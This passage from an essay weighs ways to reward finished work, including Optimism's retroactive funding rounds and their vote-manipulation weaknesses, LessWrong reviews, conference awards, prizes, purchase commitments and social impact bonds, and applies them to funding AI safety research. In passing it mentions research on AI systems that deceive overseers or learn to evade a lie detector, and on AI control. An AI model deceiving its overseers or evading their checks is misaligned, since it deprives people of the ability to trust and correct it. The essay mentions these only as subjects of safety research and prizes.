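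Buterin thought the winners of Optimism's round were somewhat better than those of a comparable Gitcoin round. But Optimism had used a small group of experts to judge finished work, while Gitcoin had let the public choose, often among promising new projects. He couldn't tell whether the experts or the hindsight had made the difference, so the round was weak evidence for his claim that the past is easier to judge than the future.

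He also worried about projects that few voters understood. Ethereum.cn publishes technical material in Chinese, and almost none of the voters could tell whether it was excellent or whether anyone read it. Recruiting voters from more countries and specialities might give each project one to five people who understood it. But the other voters would still affect the result, because leaving a project blank counted as a vote to give it nothing.

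The voters also argued about whether to favour projects with no other income. Buterin imagined a young developer who has a 50% chance of a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of succeeding some other way. If the two are independent, she has a 35% chance of ending up with nothing. If the voters give the rewards to people who haven't succeeded elsewhere, that chance falls to 20%, which might persuade her to turn down a safe job. But voters would then have to investigate everyone's finances, and applicants would have a reason to look poor. Buterin wanted voters to favour projects without other income only slightly. In Round 3, several voters raised the issue again, objecting that the application form did not ask about venture capital.

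Round 2 paid 195 recipients. Voters had to review nearly 200 projects, many outside their expertise, according to *Maximizing the impact of RetroPGF*. They also had to name an amount for each, and one enthusiastic voter could raise a project's mean considerably. Round 3 used the median instead. One voter liked this because it made collusion harder and did not penalise a project for appearing on fewer ballots.

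Round 3 was also far bigger. Its budget of 30 million OP, Optimism's own token, was the largest of any round, according to *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*. Cuesta Cañada (2024) reports in *RetroPGF 3* that 1,594 people and projects applied. Reviewers excluded 967 of them, mostly for spam and broken rules, and 145 voters then had 643 applications to consider. The median voter spent 16 hours on the round, or about a minute and a half per application if divided evenly.

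Voters coped by choosing projects they already knew. A project needed 17 votes to receive anything, so less familiar applicants wrote to voters to ask for support. In a small, unrepresentative poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 such messages each. Some called the round a popularity contest. Optimism had let voters publish lists of suggested amounts, hoping that specialists would guide other voters, but most of the 20 most popular lists gave no clear reasons. A few voters used lists to promote their own projects.

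The 501 payments were fairly even again. A recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP and the median recipient got 45,000. Protocol Guild, which represents more than 100 full-time contributors, received the most, 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 per contributor. People who applied as individuals averaged about 15,000.

Optimism was also unhappy about who had won. The top fifth of applications by fees received only 5% of the rewards. The voters had mostly rewarded software that serves Ethereum as a whole. They may have been right about its value, but Optimism wanted to fund work that helped its own network grow.

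### Voting on metrics and algorithms

Applicants in Round 3 reported their own results, and many chose flattering figures that voters could not compare. Optimism limited Round 4 to applications running on its network, where it could count users and transactions itself. Voters chose which metrics should matter instead of rating each project.

Carl Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which analyses open-source software and supplied data to the programme. He reviewed the change in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. Voters found the task much easier. A few projects received far more than the rest, and voters generally thought these deserved it. But the metrics missed quality and momentum, and worked badly for the newest kinds of application. Optimism had also promised extra money for open-source code, but found the rule too complicated to enforce consistently.

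The voters also disagreed about which metrics mattered. In *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, Cervone sorted their ballots into three blocs.

In Round 5, voters went back to judging projects, but with a much smaller workload. Each voter considered one category of 20 to 30 projects, according to Open Source Observer. Voters also set the size of the round, and 62 of the 111 chose the maximum of 8 million OP. Optimism compared the choices of experts and non-experts, which differed considerably. After seeing both, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' allocation.

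Payments again varied little between projects, and Cervone explained that a team could exploit this by splitting its work into smaller projects. Many voters like to give every useful project 1 or 2% of the money, and few will give any project more than 10%. He recalled that a large project might get 3 to 5%, while five smaller projects from the same team might get 5 to 10% between them. He concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much. This is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to pay large sums for exceptional work.

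In 2025, Optimism asked voters to choose algorithms, which then calculated rewards every month for six months. One option, described by Open Source Observer, favoured fast-growing projects, and another favoured those that kept their users. Open Source Observer puts the budget for applications at 8 million OP, half of the round's 16 million.

The other half was for developer tools, which users of an application never see. Open Source Observer traced them through lists of the components in each application, activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and information about the projects. A software library qualified if at least three application developers had imported it. By July, 38 open-source libraries had earned 82% of the tool rewards. The largest award was about 14 times the median, compared with six times for the top 1% in Round 3. This method finds obscure work that hundreds of other projects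 depend on, which Round 3's voters could not easily do.

The vote on algorithms was a failure. *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that many voters looked up how their favourite projects would do under each algorithm and picked accordingly, while others did not understand the technical choices. Developers liked the monthly payments but disliked large changes to the formula, which they could not plan around. Optimism ended voting on algorithms and left Open Source Observer to maintain them. Voters kept control of the budget and the kinds of work it covered.

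Briman and colleagues describe Filecoin's retroactive rounds as using mechanisms similar to Optimism's. On Avalanche, only the top 40 projects on a public leaderboard are eligible in each round. Blockchain News (2026) praises this scheme because a project either produces transactions or doesn't, but a team could respond by producing transactions nobody needs. Optimism's more elaborate algorithms had the same weakness to some degree, and in mid-2025 Optimism still described measuring the quality of use as an open research problem.

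### How voters could manipulate the result

Briman and colleagues proved that a voter could sometimes gain by misreporting her views under every rule Optimism used in Rounds 1 to 4. Suppose two voters are dividing money between two projects, and each project gets the mean of the shares they propose. The first voter thinks the projects deserve 75% and 25%, and the second wants to give everything to the second project. If both vote honestly, the first project gets 37.5%. If the first voter instead proposes giving it 100%, it gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% she thinks it deserves.

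In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for other weaknesses. The Optimism Foundation provided some of their funding. Under Round 1's rule, two voters with different favourites could raise both projects' scores by trading support. If each voter gives all 100 of her votes to her own favourite, each project scores 10. If both split their votes evenly between the two projects, each project scores about 14.

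Round 3 left out blank votes when calculating medians, which allowed another trick. If five voters give a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand OP, the median is 30 thousand. Two opponents who leave it blank have no effect, but if they each give it a single token, the median drops to 20 thousand. The trick could backfire if projects needed a minimum number of votes to qualify, because the opponents' votes would count toward that minimum.

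These proofs show that manipulation was possible, but neither paper shows that it happened. Briman and colleagues recommended a different rule, which adds imaginary votes and adjusts them until the medians add up to the budget. Under this rule, no voter can gain by misreporting when there are more than two projects. In simulations, voters were harder to bribe than under the old rules, but the results were only slightly closer, if at all, to the "true" allocation than the medians of Rounds 3 and 4.

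The researchers had generated all the simulated ballots from one vote, which they defined as the true allocation. This is reasonable for comparing ways to count votes, but it assumes that voters are right apart from random differences between them. If every voter overrates the same famous project, a better counting rule will reproduce that mistake more accurately.

### Did developers build anything different?

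After five rounds, Cervone wrote that there was not yet any data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes. He thought one round a year for each kind of work gave far too little feedback. The best-documented responses to the money were the spam, the lobbying and the incentive to split projects, which all concern how people applied. However, one forum member said that projects had begun to treat Optimism's metrics as a guide to what it would fund.

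Open Source Observer (2025) tried to measure the effect of the application rewards. From January to June 2025, the value of users' deposits in applications on Optimism's family of networks rose by $417 million, while it fell by $580 million on Arbitrum, a rival. Projects that received retroactive funding held more than 85% of the deposits on Optimism's networks and grew, while the others shrank.

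The algorithm paid projects partly for attracting deposits, which weakens this evidence, because the funded group would have done better than the rest even if the money had had no effect. A fairer test would compare projects that narrowly qualified with others that narrowly missed out. The comparison with Arbitrum avoids this problem but covers only two networks, which differ in many other ways.

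Optimism's income is a rougher check. In the first half of 2025, it earned 3,177 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and paid application developers the equivalent of 2,713 ETH. In the comparable period for Round 4, it had earned 3,258 ETH and paid them the equivalent of 5,820 ETH. Payments fell by more than half and income by about 2.5%. This is little evidence that the larger payments had brought in more business, though developers might respond only slowly to lower rewards.

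### The programme stops

The Optimism Budget Board's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* (2025) put the first draft of the next budget at 20 million OP. This was 25% more OP than the year before but worth 31% less in ETH, because the token had lost about 45% of its value against ETH. A developer expecting a fixed number of tokens would have borne that loss. The board's later options totaled only about 5 million OP. Applications would get at most 1.35 million OP, a limit that passed in July 2025, according to the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025).

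In January 2026, the Foundation paused the programme for at least twelve months. *Guide to Season 9* (2026) explains that Optimism wanted to focus on its core software and on business customers, and that letting the community allocate money no longer suited its strategy. The Foundation also planned to propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP it had reserved for retroactive funding. In a later forum debate, *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund*, a commenter claimed that the spending had not produced the return Optimism wanted, though the Foundation itself had attributed the pause to strategy.

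### What carries over to AI safety

Optimism could count an application's transactions within a month, and it collected fees on them. The fees gave it a way to check its voters' decisions against a figure that did not come from the voters. Optimism noticed that Round 3 had given little to the applications that earned the most, and it changed the rules, though it might have been wrong to care so much about fees.

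A foundation that pays for AI safety research earns no more if the research halves the risk of a catastrophe than if it is useless. It can base payments on citations or downloads, but if those counts are misleading, it won't find out through lost income. It would have to look for errors deliberately, for instance by asking experts to examine a random sample of highly paid projects without telling them the scores.

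Within AI safety research, software is the closest match to the open-source projects Optimism funded. Suppose several laboratories publish the code they use to test models, and most of it relies on the same small library. A funder could trace those connections as Open Source Observer did and pay the library's authors, even if a panel had never heard of them. This would work only where the code is public, and it would show only that people ran the tests. Optimism never found a way to measure the quality of use, which is most of what matters for safety tests.

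For theory, policy work and most experiments, a funder would still need people to judge whole projects. Round 5 is some evidence for giving each judge a short list of projects in a field she knows. AI safety is so small, however, that many of those judges would have the same conflicts of interest as in the certificate rounds. Cervone's observation about comparisons may help with setting the amounts. Judges could rank the projects, and the funder could announce in advance how much it will pay for each rank, so that nobody has to decide whether one paper was six times or sixty times better than another. But a fixed scale would overpay in a year of weak projects, and teams would still have a reason to split one good paper into three adequate ones.

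The pause is more relevant to research that takes a long time to judge. Optimism had set aside hundreds of millions of tokens, published detailed reports on its mistakes and paid out in seven rounds, but it still stopped less than five years after the proposal. Someone who started a two-year software project in early 2025 hoping for a reward could now finish it with nobody offering to pay. A safety researcher whose work takes ten years to judge would need a funder to keep both its money and its priorities for twice as long as Optimism did.

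## Simpler ways to reward work that has proved its worth

Most rewards for past work don't involve a tradable certificate. Optimism paid for finished software without issuing any, websites hold votes on old essays, conferences honour old papers, sponsors offer prizes, and foundations give more money to groups that have done well. Certificates take more effort than most of these, but they are supposed to repay the people who funded the work before anyone knew how it would turn out.

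### A vote after one or two years

Users of LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, have met every winter since 2019 to review posts that are between one and two years old. By then, the early excitement has faded and readers have had time to find flaws. Users nominate posts for two weeks, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. They then spend a month writing reviews, and posts with at least one review go to a final vote.

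Each voter has 500 points to allocate, according to *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement for the latest review. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can cast at most eleven of the strongest votes. Users with more karma, the site's measure of reputation, have more influence on the result.

Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. They nominated 671 of these, and 196 got both a review and a positive vote total, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. The site chose 50 to display as the best of the year. In all, 94 reviewers and 363 voters took part.

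Safety research had mixed results in the previous year's ranking, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. A paper on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their safeguards, came first. A proposal to build small examples of misaligned AI for study came 16th. But *Towards Monosemanticity*, which broke a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, came only 74th. The post that introduced developmental interpretability, the agenda behind Timaeus, missed the top 50 by three places. A critique of interpretability research came 26th, so voters may have been sceptical of the field. They may also have been rating the posts they had read and enjoyed, which would put technical papers at a disadvantage.

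The prizes have been modest. The two best posts from 2021 earned $800 each, and others earned between $100 and $600. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, the organiser regretted that the collapse of FTX had kept the prizes small, and wasn't sure how rewarding they were when many authors already had jobs that paid them to write. Reviewers had received $4,425 in total by late January 2023, with a top prize of $200, according to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. Writers of the best posts from 2018 and 2019 waited about ten months after the results to learn who would be paid. LessWrong lists no prizes for authors in the years since 2021.

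Few people would start a research project for a small chance of $800 two years later, so the incentive is mostly reputation. The feedback is better than with certificates, because reviewers explain their judgments, and an author learns more from that than from a fall in the price of her certificate. For example, visitors who skim the list of best posts see John Wentworth's objections to AI control next to the post that won.

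One commenter complained that the review picks out only the best posts, and said a community worried about fooling itself should also look for popular posts that turned out to be false. A defender answered that anyone can compare a post's original popularity with its place in the review. Critics also have a reason not to review a bad post, because a post needs a review to reach the final vote and writing the first one helps it qualify.

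Some researchers doubt that this kind of review would work for technical safety research. In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and to say little about its details. An organiser thought it might be best to check the details soon after publication and assess the larger value after about two years. Another participant had considered starting a journal that would pay reviewers and return a first review within two weeks. In his ideal version, traders would bet on each paper's eventual impact, and reviewers who forecast well would gain influence. A retroactive funder could use such a journal without issuing certificates to investors.

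### Awards after ten years

Machine-learning conferences wait longer before rewarding work. ICLR (2026), one of the largest, gave its Test of Time awards to two papers from its 2016 meeting after its programme chairs reviewed that year's papers. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure at another large conference. An organiser of the 2016 meeting shortlisted eight papers based on their citations and reputation, then asked leading researchers in each subfield about the papers' long-term effect. This procedure takes far less work than an Optimism round. Neither conference's announcement mentions a cash prize.

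None of these winners was a safety paper, and neither was the NeurIPS (2025) winner, which presented a method for finding objects in images and had more than 56,700 citations. The closest to one was the runner-up for the first ICLR award (ICLR, 2024). It showed that changes to an image that are almost invisible to people can fool a neural network, and it helped start a field of research on attacks and defences. ACL (2026), an association for research on language and computing, honoured a 2016 paper on detecting hate speech that first appeared at a student workshop, where a grantmaker would have been unlikely to look for lasting work.

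Safety research was a small field ten years ago, which explains much of its absence from these awards. The rules also exclude some safety work. ICML considers only papers that it accepted, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research problems from 2016, appeared online rather than at a conference. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences did appear at NeurIPS, so it could win there in 2027. Its influence would be easy to show, but the judges would not have to decide whether that influence made AI safer. ICML's latest winner was chosen partly for helping people train language models with reinforcement learning, which someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count against it.

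Safety papers do better in the awards that conferences give immediately. In 2026, ICML gave an honourable mention to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studied whether models trained against a lie detector become honest or learn to evade it. The award for position papers went to a paper arguing that censors can use alignment methods. The programme chairs chose the shortlist for the main awards partly on "longevity potential", so these honours partly reflect predictions about which papers will last. ICLR (2026) acknowledges that its choice of outstanding papers is subjective and can overlook excellent work, and it looks forward to seeing in 2036 which papers have lasted.

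The older awards already allow such a comparison. In 2016, ICLR's best-paper awards went to work on compressing neural networks and on networks that learn to run programs. Neither paper won the conference's Test of Time award in 2026. ICML's Test of Time winner had not won a best-paper award in 2016 either. Two conferences are a small sample, and the later judges could see citation counts, but opinions of the papers evidently changed over ten years. Test of Time awards give useful feedback about which work lasts but hardly any incentive, because a researcher can't plan to write one of the two most influential papers at a conference.

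### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize can offer a much larger incentive, provided the sponsor knows what to ask for. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Anyone could measure this decline, and it might reveal a danger that grows with model size. The organisers offered $250,000 and received 99 entries, but awarded only eleven third prizes because nothing met the standard for the top two tiers. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the eleven tasks on models trained with five times as much computing power, and only four of the tasks still showed the pattern. The organisers had defined success precisely and judged it correctly, but their definition covered only the models they could test.

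The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, set a harder problem in its ELK prize that year. It wanted a way to make an AI system report what it knows, even when a false answer would please its overseers more. For each proposal, the judges tried to think of a situation in which it would fail, though failing to find one would not have proved that none existed. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, but nobody solved the problem.

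More recent prizes have mostly been for tools or for progress in general. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety divided $250,000 among eight benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing models. In 2024, Nat Friedman and others offered $45,000 for a better understanding of Mixtral, a language model that anyone can download, and Manifund agreed to host the contest. There is no agreed measure of understanding, so competitors would have had to guess what would impress the judge, as investors did in the certificate rounds.

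In a purchase commitment, funders go further and promise to buy a product in quantity once it exists. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for at most $3.50 a dose, and the donors added another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses. The manufacturers had to build the factories first and received money from the commitment only for vaccine they delivered.

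The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Companies had developed three vaccines, more than 150 million children had received them, and the programme had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It is uncertain how much of this the commitment caused, since the donors might have bought vaccine in some other way. A pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries and improved versions were close to ready, so the commitment is better evidence that a buyer can get factories built than that it can lead to a discovery that is still far off.

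The buyers could specify the vaccine they wanted because doctors already knew the disease. They could list the strains it had to cover and the immune response it had to produce, and regulators could test for both. Countries also had to ask for the vaccine, which would have exposed a product that met the terms but was useless in practice. A buyer of safety research could promise $1 million for a tool that finds 95% of the hidden flaws an independent team plants in a model. But the dangerous flaws in a future model may be of a kind nobody knows how to plant. A developer could meet the terms with a tool that finds only the planted kind, and the buyer would still have to pay.

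Commitments therefore suit work that comes after the main discovery, such as turning a known test into reliable software or repeating an experiment on each new model. They motivate the work but provide little feedback beyond whether the product met the terms. They also include no repayment for early backers, although a company can use a firm order to raise money.

### Social impact bonds

Social impact bonds are more like certificates, because outside investors first fund a public service and a government repays them with a return if the service meets an agreed target. The first began in 2010 at a prison in Peterborough, England, with £5 million from seventeen investors to help men leaving after short sentences. Reconvictions fell by 9% relative to a comparison group, more than the 7.5% the contract required, and the investors got their money back plus a return of about 3% a year. By then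 the government had ended the programme early because it was changing probation services across the country.

The first American social impact bond funded lessons for teenagers at the Rikers Island jail in New York. An evaluation found no drop in reoffending, so the city paid nothing. Goldman Sachs had lent $7.2 million, but Bloomberg Philanthropies had guaranteed $6 million of it, so a charity bore most of the loss that private investors were supposed to take.

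Reviews of the wider record are lukewarm. Emily Gustafsson-Wright and colleagues at the Brookings Institution examined the first 38 bonds in 2015. They thought the bonds had made governments and charities pay more attention to results, but the contracts were complicated and expensive to arrange. In 2018, Alec Fraser and colleagues found that researchers had produced little empirical evidence for either the hopes or the warnings about the bonds. Even when a service works, researchers can't tell whether the bond improved it unless they compare the service with a similar one paid for in the ordinary way.

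The bonds provide both an incentive and feedback when they have a clear outcome and a comparison group. Peterborough could use court records to measure the outcome and thousands of similar prisoners elsewhere as the comparison group. Even with these advantages, its investors earned well below the 10% return used in the earlier examples. AI safety has nothing comparable to Peterborough's data, except perhaps applicants rejected from training programmes.

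### Larger grants to groups with good records

A foundation can also reward good work by making the next grant bigger. In a comment on the retrospective *What happened to impact markets?*, a reader proposed giving the best grantees extra money to use as they wish. The retrospective's author replied that Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, was already doing more of this, with very large grants to groups such as Redwood Research. He thought this achieved many of the benefits of an impact market, though ideally the early funders would be repaid too.

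This method solves the researcher's cash problem after the first project, because each success brings advance funding for the next one. Christiano and Grace had suggested gradually expanding small successful projects for this reason. The foundation can also check the next plan for possible harm before paying. A team that succeeded through a reckless gamble may have hurt its chances of further funding.

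Past success is partly luck, however. Suppose one team in ten is excellent and succeeds in 60% of its projects, while the others succeed in 20%. After one success, a team has only a 25% chance of being excellent. After three in a row, the chance is 75%, but if each project takes two years, the foundation has waited six years for that evidence. New teams have no record at all, and an excellent theorist may have no visible success for a decade.

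The donor who paid for the first project gets nothing back. A foundation could give such donors more money to distribute, as regranting programmes can by inviting successful regranters back. A donor who backed three unknown teams that later did well has shown an ability that the foundation lacks. This approach rewards good judgement without a certificate, but it would appeal only to people who want to give money away, not to investors who want to keep their profit.

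### Shares in companies that do safety work

Manifund's 2026 retrospective argues that founders should set up ordinary companies instead of using impact markets to repay early backers. They could also set up public benefit corporations, which are companies with a stated social purpose. A charitable fund could buy shares early, and a larger funder could later become the company's customer. Courts and custom already settle who owns what and how employees and investors share the gains.

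Suppose a charitable fund pays $200,000 for a fifth of a new company that tests AI models. Four years later, a foundation that admires the tests invests in the company at a $5 million valuation and offers to buy out the early investors. The fund sells its fifth for $1 million, enough for five more investments of the same size. The founders keep a stake and don't have to explain a new kind of certificate to anyone. The foundation could instead pay the company a prize, but the company might owe tax on it, and the investors would benefit only through a dividend or a higher share price.

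A share covers everything the company does, including its future work, whereas a certificate can cover one finished paper. If the testing company later sells a product that makes models more capable, shareholders profit from that too. As with Apollo's fundraising, the share price would reflect expected profits as well as safety. A public benefit corporation's directors have to consider both its social purpose and its shareholders, who can replace them. Testers who depend on AI companies for income have a further reason to avoid publishing a damaging result.

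Much safety work has no paying customer. Once a proof that a training method can't produce honest systems is published, anyone can use it for free. No AI company would pay a group to campaign for stricter rules on that company. The only likely customer for such work is a foundation, so the investors are again betting on whether one particular donor will like the results. Incorporation settles how to divide the payment but doesn't make the payment more likely.

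The retrospective concedes that much of the best AI safety work happens in charities, such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, and MATS, which trains researchers. American charities can't sell shares, so certificates may still be useful to them. The same reader suggested limiting an impact market to the graduates of a single fellowship. The author liked the idea but said that at some point it "devolves into a prize". Manifund already thought a prize would have served the Manifold Community Fund as well.

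### A fund that pays after one, three and ten years

The reader's other suggestion was to let people apply for large payments for work they had already completed. A safety fund with $1 million could make these payments on three dates, to reward sound work quickly and keep some money for work that lasts. Suppose it allocates $300,000 to payments after one year, $400,000 after three years and $300,000 after ten, and earns 5% a year on unspent money. Suppose also that twenty projects enter, each costing $30,000.

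| Payment date | Money available | What judges can assess | Projects paid | Payment per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $315,000 | Whether another team can repeat the result | 10 | $31,500 |
| 3 years | $463,000 | Whether it holds for newer models and whether laboratories use it | 5 | $92,600 |
| 10 years | $489,000 | Whether it worked on far more capable systems, and roughly what would have happened without it | 2 | $244,300 |

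On the first date, judges could use paid reviewers and AI agents that rerun experiments. On the second, they could ask laboratories in confidence which methods they had kept. The third round would resemble a test-of-time award, except that the judges would have to ask whether the work's influence was good. They would still be estimating its effect on risk, so the fund shouldn't save all its money for the third date.

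Waiting also reduces the amount of work the fund can support. If backers require a 10% annual return, the expected payments are worth about $955,000 to them today if the fund pays everything after one year, $870,000 if it pays after three and $628,000 if it pays after ten. Under the three-date plan, the payments are worth $823,000, or about $41,000 for each of the twenty projects. A backer who pays a project's full $30,000 cost therefore needs about 73% of its certificate. If she thinks the fund has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, she needs 88%.

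Suppose she gets 75%, the researchers keep the rest, and each later payment goes to projects that also won the earlier ones.

| Result | Number of projects | Total payments | Backer's share with a certificate | Backer's share without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never paid | 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Paid after 1 year | 5 | $31,500 | $23,600 | $0 |
| Paid after 1 and 3 years | 3 | $124,100 | $93,100 | $0 |
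| Paid on all three dates | 2 | $368,400 | $276,300 | $0 |

With certificates, fifteen of the twenty backers lose money, and the other five earn enough to bring the average return slightly above 10% a year. Without certificates, the backers are donors and the researchers receive the whole payment. This gives the researchers a stronger incentive to do well, but somebody still has to give them the first $30,000.

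The researchers could sign a short contract promising to repay the donor's $30,000 out of their first payment, if they get one, without creating anything to trade. Half of the projects would receive that payment, so a donor who supported all twenty would recover $300,000 of her $600,000 after a year and could give it away again. This is a good deal for a donor who expected nothing back, but an investor who wants a profit would also need a share of the later payments.

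The fund should let projects it passed over enter again, because a theory may take ten years to show its value. It should also refuse to pay for work that was reckless when it began. Making the largest payment last gives some further protection. If a method that looked good after three years turns out to have done harm, the fund can withhold about two-thirds of what a complete success would have earned, though it can't recover what it has already paid.

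A tradable certificate would let the backer sell her share after the three-year payment and fund another project seven years sooner. At that point, five projects are still competing for two payments of $244,300 each. Her 75% share of one project's chance is worth about $37,600 if the buyer also requires a 10% annual return. But the buyer would have to judge which of the five projects is most likely to matter in ten years, and be confident that the fund will still exist to pay.
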